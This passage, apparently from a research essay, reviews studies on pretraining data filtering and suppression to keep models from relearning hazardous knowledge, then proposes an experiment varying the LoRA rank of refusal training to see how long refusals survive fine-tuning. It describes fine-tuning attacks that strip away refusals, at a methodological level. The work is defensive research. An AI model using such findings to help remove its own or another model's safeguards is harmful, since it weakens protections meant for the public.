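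O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless questions on nearby topics as a proxy. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing relevant documents from the training data. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents without visibly reducing unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breakers. The filtered models could still use the removed information when it appeared in the prompt.

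This supports the suppression explanation, but only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another group's models, which were trained on data with toxic and other harmful text filtered out. Those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas willingness to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular facts. Filtering may therefore limit what a model can reveal once it stops refusing, without making its refusals harder to remove.

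Developers can also suppress knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless test case. They removed medical documents from the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

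At one billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. With a standard unlearning method applied after pretraining, it needed only about 1.5 times as many as after filtering. The advantage of suppression during pretraining grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model (113 million parameters). General text prediction worsened only slightly, though knowledge of biology suffered somewhat.

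Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Filtering alone lasted for 0.1 million tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models, subjects and measures of success. Learning to predict medical text in general is probably easier than learning enough specialised facts to answer difficult questions.

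Glarou and Jaggi found that, for the same number of suppression steps, suppression was harder to undo when it began 60% of the way through pretraining than when it began at the start. Starting early mainly helped larger models keep their other knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi did not study refusal or the rank of the changes, so their results don't show whether a similar approach would make refusal more durable.

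### An experiment that varies only rank

None of these studies tested link 5 by varying only the rank of the safety update. Such a test looks feasible, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman have used rank-one updates to teach refusal, and Mou and colleagues have done safety training at several LoRA ranks.

Researchers could train copies of one base model on the same refusals, giving each copy a different LoRA rank limit, such as 1, 8 or 64. These limits are only maximums, so they would need to measure the stable rank and recovery rank of each finished update. They could keep the updates the same size by penalising departures from a chosen size during training. They would then merge each update into the model's weights, so that later training would work the same way on every copy.

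Two updates can in principle be the same size and produce the same refusal rate, as the shared and separate updates in the earlier linear example show. The copies should also have similar odds of refusing over complying on each request, because two models can both refuse every request while one is much closer to answering. LoX appears to work by increasing the margin between refusing and complying. Measuring how much each update changes the later tokens of harmful answers would show whether a difference in token depth could explain the results.

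The last step would be to fine-tune every copy on the same harmless data and, separately, on the same harmful data, and count the training steps until each copy answered half of a fixed set of harmful requests. Each test would need many repeats, since the three LoX runs ranged from 12% to 77%.

If refusal lasted longer in the higher-rank copies on both kinds of data, that would directly support link 5. If rank made no difference, developers would do better to work on how strong refusal is, how far it extends into the answer, or how varied the training data is. If refusal lasted longer in the lower-rank copies, concentrating it in fewer directions would be protecting it, as we would expect if most fine-tuning misses a small set of directions.

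The linear example suggests a fourth possibility, that higher rank helps against harmful data but not against harmless data. Harmful data may push against the response that all refusals share, while harmless data pushes in more varied directions.
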